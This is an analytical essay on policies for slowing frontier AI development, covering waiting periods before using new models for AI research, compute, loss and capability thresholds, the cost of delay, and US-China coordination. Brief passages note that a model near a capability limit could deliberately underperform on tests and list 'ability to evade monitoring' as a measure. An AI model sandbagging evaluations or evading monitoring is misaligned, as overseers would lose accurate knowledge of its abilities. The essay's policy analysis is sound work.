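Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days. The law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Both waits give people time to test the model, but the model does not have to pass any test before the company can use it. Amodei leaves that requirement to the separate capability thresholds.

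Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop building such models altogether, calculates that the 14-day waits would gain very little time. If six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point when nobody can stop it, the waits add up to 84 days. He points out that even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

The actual delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose a company works at 1.5 times its unaided speed with the old model and at twice that unaided speed with the new one. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 10.5 days with the new one, so it loses only 3.5 days. If research is ten times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the company loses 12.6 days.

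| Waiting period | Delay if the new model is a third faster | Delay if it is ten times as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 12.6 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 15 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 81 days | 4 |

(The last column assumes that each model must help to build the next and that training takes no time.)

A waiting period would do little while each model is only somewhat better than the last. It would do much more if self-improvement took off, which is the case it is meant for. The 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would be a meaningful limit in a takeoff, but 14 days would hardly restrain anyone, because it would allow 26 generations a year. For comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 five months apart.

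The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, connects Anthropic's choice of 14 days to pressure from investors, who had bought shares in the company only weeks before. Competition is the other likely reason. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days for every model while others waited for none could soon fall behind. A law would avoid this by delaying all of them. Amodei says even a short wait prevents a model from going straight to work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

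The wait is probably most useful as a trial of the rule. Embedded evaluators could find out whether staff follow it and how often they disagree about what counts as capability research. Anthropic made a larger concession when it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

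### Four options for American law

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already proposed a longer waiting period in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options, which they developed in less than a week and call tentative.

| Option | Example | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving the strongest models for a while | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Auditors check how companies use their computers |
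| Reserve computing power for other uses | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Auditors check the shares, and companies publish the safety work |
| Limit which models may do AI research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months earlier | Auditors check which models researchers use |
| Cap the total risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk |

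The second option would leave a company only 5% of its computing power for everything else, including research to improve its models. A company that now spends half its computing power on such research would have to cut that share by nine-tenths. Requiring companies to publish their safety work is a clever way to deal with the overlap between safety and capabilities research. An auditor doesn't have to decide which kind a project is, because a company has little reason to put valuable secrets into work its competitors will read.

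But this option depends on knowing how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this split partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a measure of the split, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Outsiders would still need to verify the numbers.

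The third option is a waiting period about three to four times as long as Amodei's. If Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could not have used the model for AI research until December. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this or the second option, but not both.

Lifland and colleagues consider the last option the best in principle because it limits the danger itself. A company could move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But their example of 1% a month is far from cautious, since it adds up to about 11% a year. They acknowledge that a careless or hostile government could abuse the system because estimates of such a risk are so subjective.

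### What should a limit measure?

For years, regulators mostly relied on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is a reasonable indicator of a model's abilities and risks. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. Caputo (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could track chips and electricity use and roughly predict what a new model would be able to do.

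That relationship has weakened. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the level at which California's main duties begin. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he adds that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. METR likewise concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

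Lowering the threshold would create the opposite problem of covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and most of those would be far behind the best. Any fixed threshold also quickly becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If developers make training three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

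Compute may work better as a limit on research than as a measure of a model's power. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that the final training run accounts for only about 10% of the computing power that companies use for research and development. The essay therefore proposes a cap on the total, a rising tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests such a cap could slow a company even when its individual models are small.

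In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. People often express it as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

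Kaplan welcomed the idea but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The figures below, from his article as cited in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how large this gap can be.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
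| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points, more than a year's progress on Anthropic's earlier trend. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is weaker than two of the others. Companies could also change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it. Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

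A limit based on capability is closer to what people worry about, but the tests are becoming less informative. Estimates of the rate of progress can also change a great deal with the choice of dates, as they did after Mythos Preview. And a company close to a limit would have a reason to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks private, which makes it harder to train for a particular score but doesn't stop a model from deliberately scoring below its ability.

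A waiting period needs the least measurement. An evaluator has to know when training ended and what staff used the model for afterwards, and both leave records. The drawback is that a waiting period delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

| Basis of the limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | Known before training begins | Misses strong models trained efficiently |
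| Compute for all research | Limits experiments as well as final training | Requires access to a company's internal records |
| Pretraining loss | Predicts a model's strength after pretraining | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability | Closest to the danger | Tests become too easy, and companies can hold scores down |
| Time | Simple to check | Ignores how dangerous the model is |

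Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems sensible, because a company could manipulate one measure more easily than all of them. But a waiting period has an advantage as a first law, because legislators could write it without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, provided they gave someone the authority to decide which models it covers.

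### Is more time worth the delay?

The case for slowing down is that people need to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it, and this takes time even if AI does most of the research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that many opponents of restraint avoid this point. If they accept that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by slowing down, and still rule out slowing down, they have no plan for those situations. He therefore considers it especially important to build the ability to slow down, whether or not anyone uses it soon.

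Delay also harms people. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, so from their point of view even a considerable risk may be worth taking. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to reach advanced capabilities quickly and then pause briefly before using them fully.

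People can disagree about delay because they estimate the risk of extinction differently, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research could reduce the risk by a tenth should accept the delay if they put the risk at 20%, which would fall by two points, but not if they put it at 1%, which would fall by only 0.1 points. Counting future generations makes delay look better, because extinction would prevent their lives.

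The first year of extra work should also do more good than the tenth, so the length and timing of a slowdown matter. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window when AI is advanced enough for safety research to be most useful but not yet seriously dangerous. A short pause before that window may leave people worse off, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and developers can advance faster than before when it ends, a problem known as an overhang.

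Suppose AI would normally take a year to pass through the window, and governments pause development for six months just before it begins. If progress then runs at double speed until it catches up, AI passes through the window in six months. The pause has moved half a year of research time from the most useful period to a less useful one. This is the worst case, since progress would probably not catch up completely. If governments instead halved the speed of progress throughout the window, it would last two years.

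Staying in the window gives attackers more time to steal or misuse the models. An overhang also grows during a long slowdown, making it cheaper for someone else to break the limit. Even so, the argument is a reason to prefer a gradual limit to a six-month pause, and to prepare the limit before anyone knows exactly when the window will open.

It is unclear whether the companies would use the time well. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs suggest that there was plenty of useful work to do, although the number doesn't show how serious the problems were. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that good engineering and moderate caution are enough. He thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence, and that the safety standards it spreads in return are still far too low.

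### Would it protect the leading companies?

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means helping to write rules that benefit the company. Limits on the pace of development give them good reason for suspicion, because customers in any other industry would object if the leading companies all slowed down together. He wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company has to slow down, each can keep its market position, earn money from existing models for longer and spend less on competing.

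The strength of the objection depends on how the limit is designed. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company could develop ordinary products without meeting its requirements. A waiting period would probably slow the leaders more than their followers, because it covers only models that are significantly more capable. The AI Futures Project's 70% rule would be harder on newcomers, because a new laboratory with no customers could not use 70% of its computing power to serve them, while OpenAI already has a huge number. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain size, but an exempt laboratory might then build the dangerous model.

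Carlsmith is more concerned about power than about profits. To make everyone slow down, a government or an international body would need to control who may develop advanced AI, and it could use that control for other purposes. This risk is smaller when a company slows down voluntarily. But a company can do that only while it is ahead, and a careful company that drops out leaves development to the others.

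### Would other countries slow down too?

Carlsmith argues that the situation between rival countries may resemble a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Many people assume that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

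To complete the example, suppose a country assigns a value of 100 to surviving in a world it leads, 70 to surviving in a shared world, 40 to surviving in a world its rival leads, and 0 to extinction. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first.

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The country goes slowly | 90% × 70 = 63 | 40% × 40 = 16 |
| The country rushes | 50% × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 16 = 33 |

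The country does better by matching its rival's pace, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs can depend on what each side expects of the other. A government that announces its rival will never cooperate may help make that true.

The result depends on the country's beliefs as well as its values. If it valued a shared world below about 56, it would rush even against a slow rival. A government that did not believe there was a risk of extinction would simply compare 100 with 70 and rush. Carlsmith accepts that such a government might not want an agreement, so others may have to persuade it of the danger before negotiating about speed.

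The usual objection in the United States is that China would use an American slowdown to catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown would also hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer advanced methods to steal. This is only partly reassuring, because Chinese developers will close the gap if they mostly make their own discoveries rather than depend heavily on American work. Open Chinese models have stayed 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking tests, which is consistent with either possibility.

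Amodei estimates that the overall American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States could use part of that time for safety, and he wants stricter export controls on chips to preserve the lead. A single 90-day wait would fit within it, especially since older models would keep working and progress would be delayed by less than 90 days. A series of waits might exceed the lead, so the wait in Amodei's law would eventually need either effective export controls or an agreement with China.

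Such an agreement would need a way to check that neither side was secretly training a stronger model. Carlsmith sees some hope in advanced AI's dependence on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to count. The United States and China have so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not show how fast either country is advancing. Counting chips will also become less informative as training becomes more efficient, because a country will need fewer chips and could hide them more easily.
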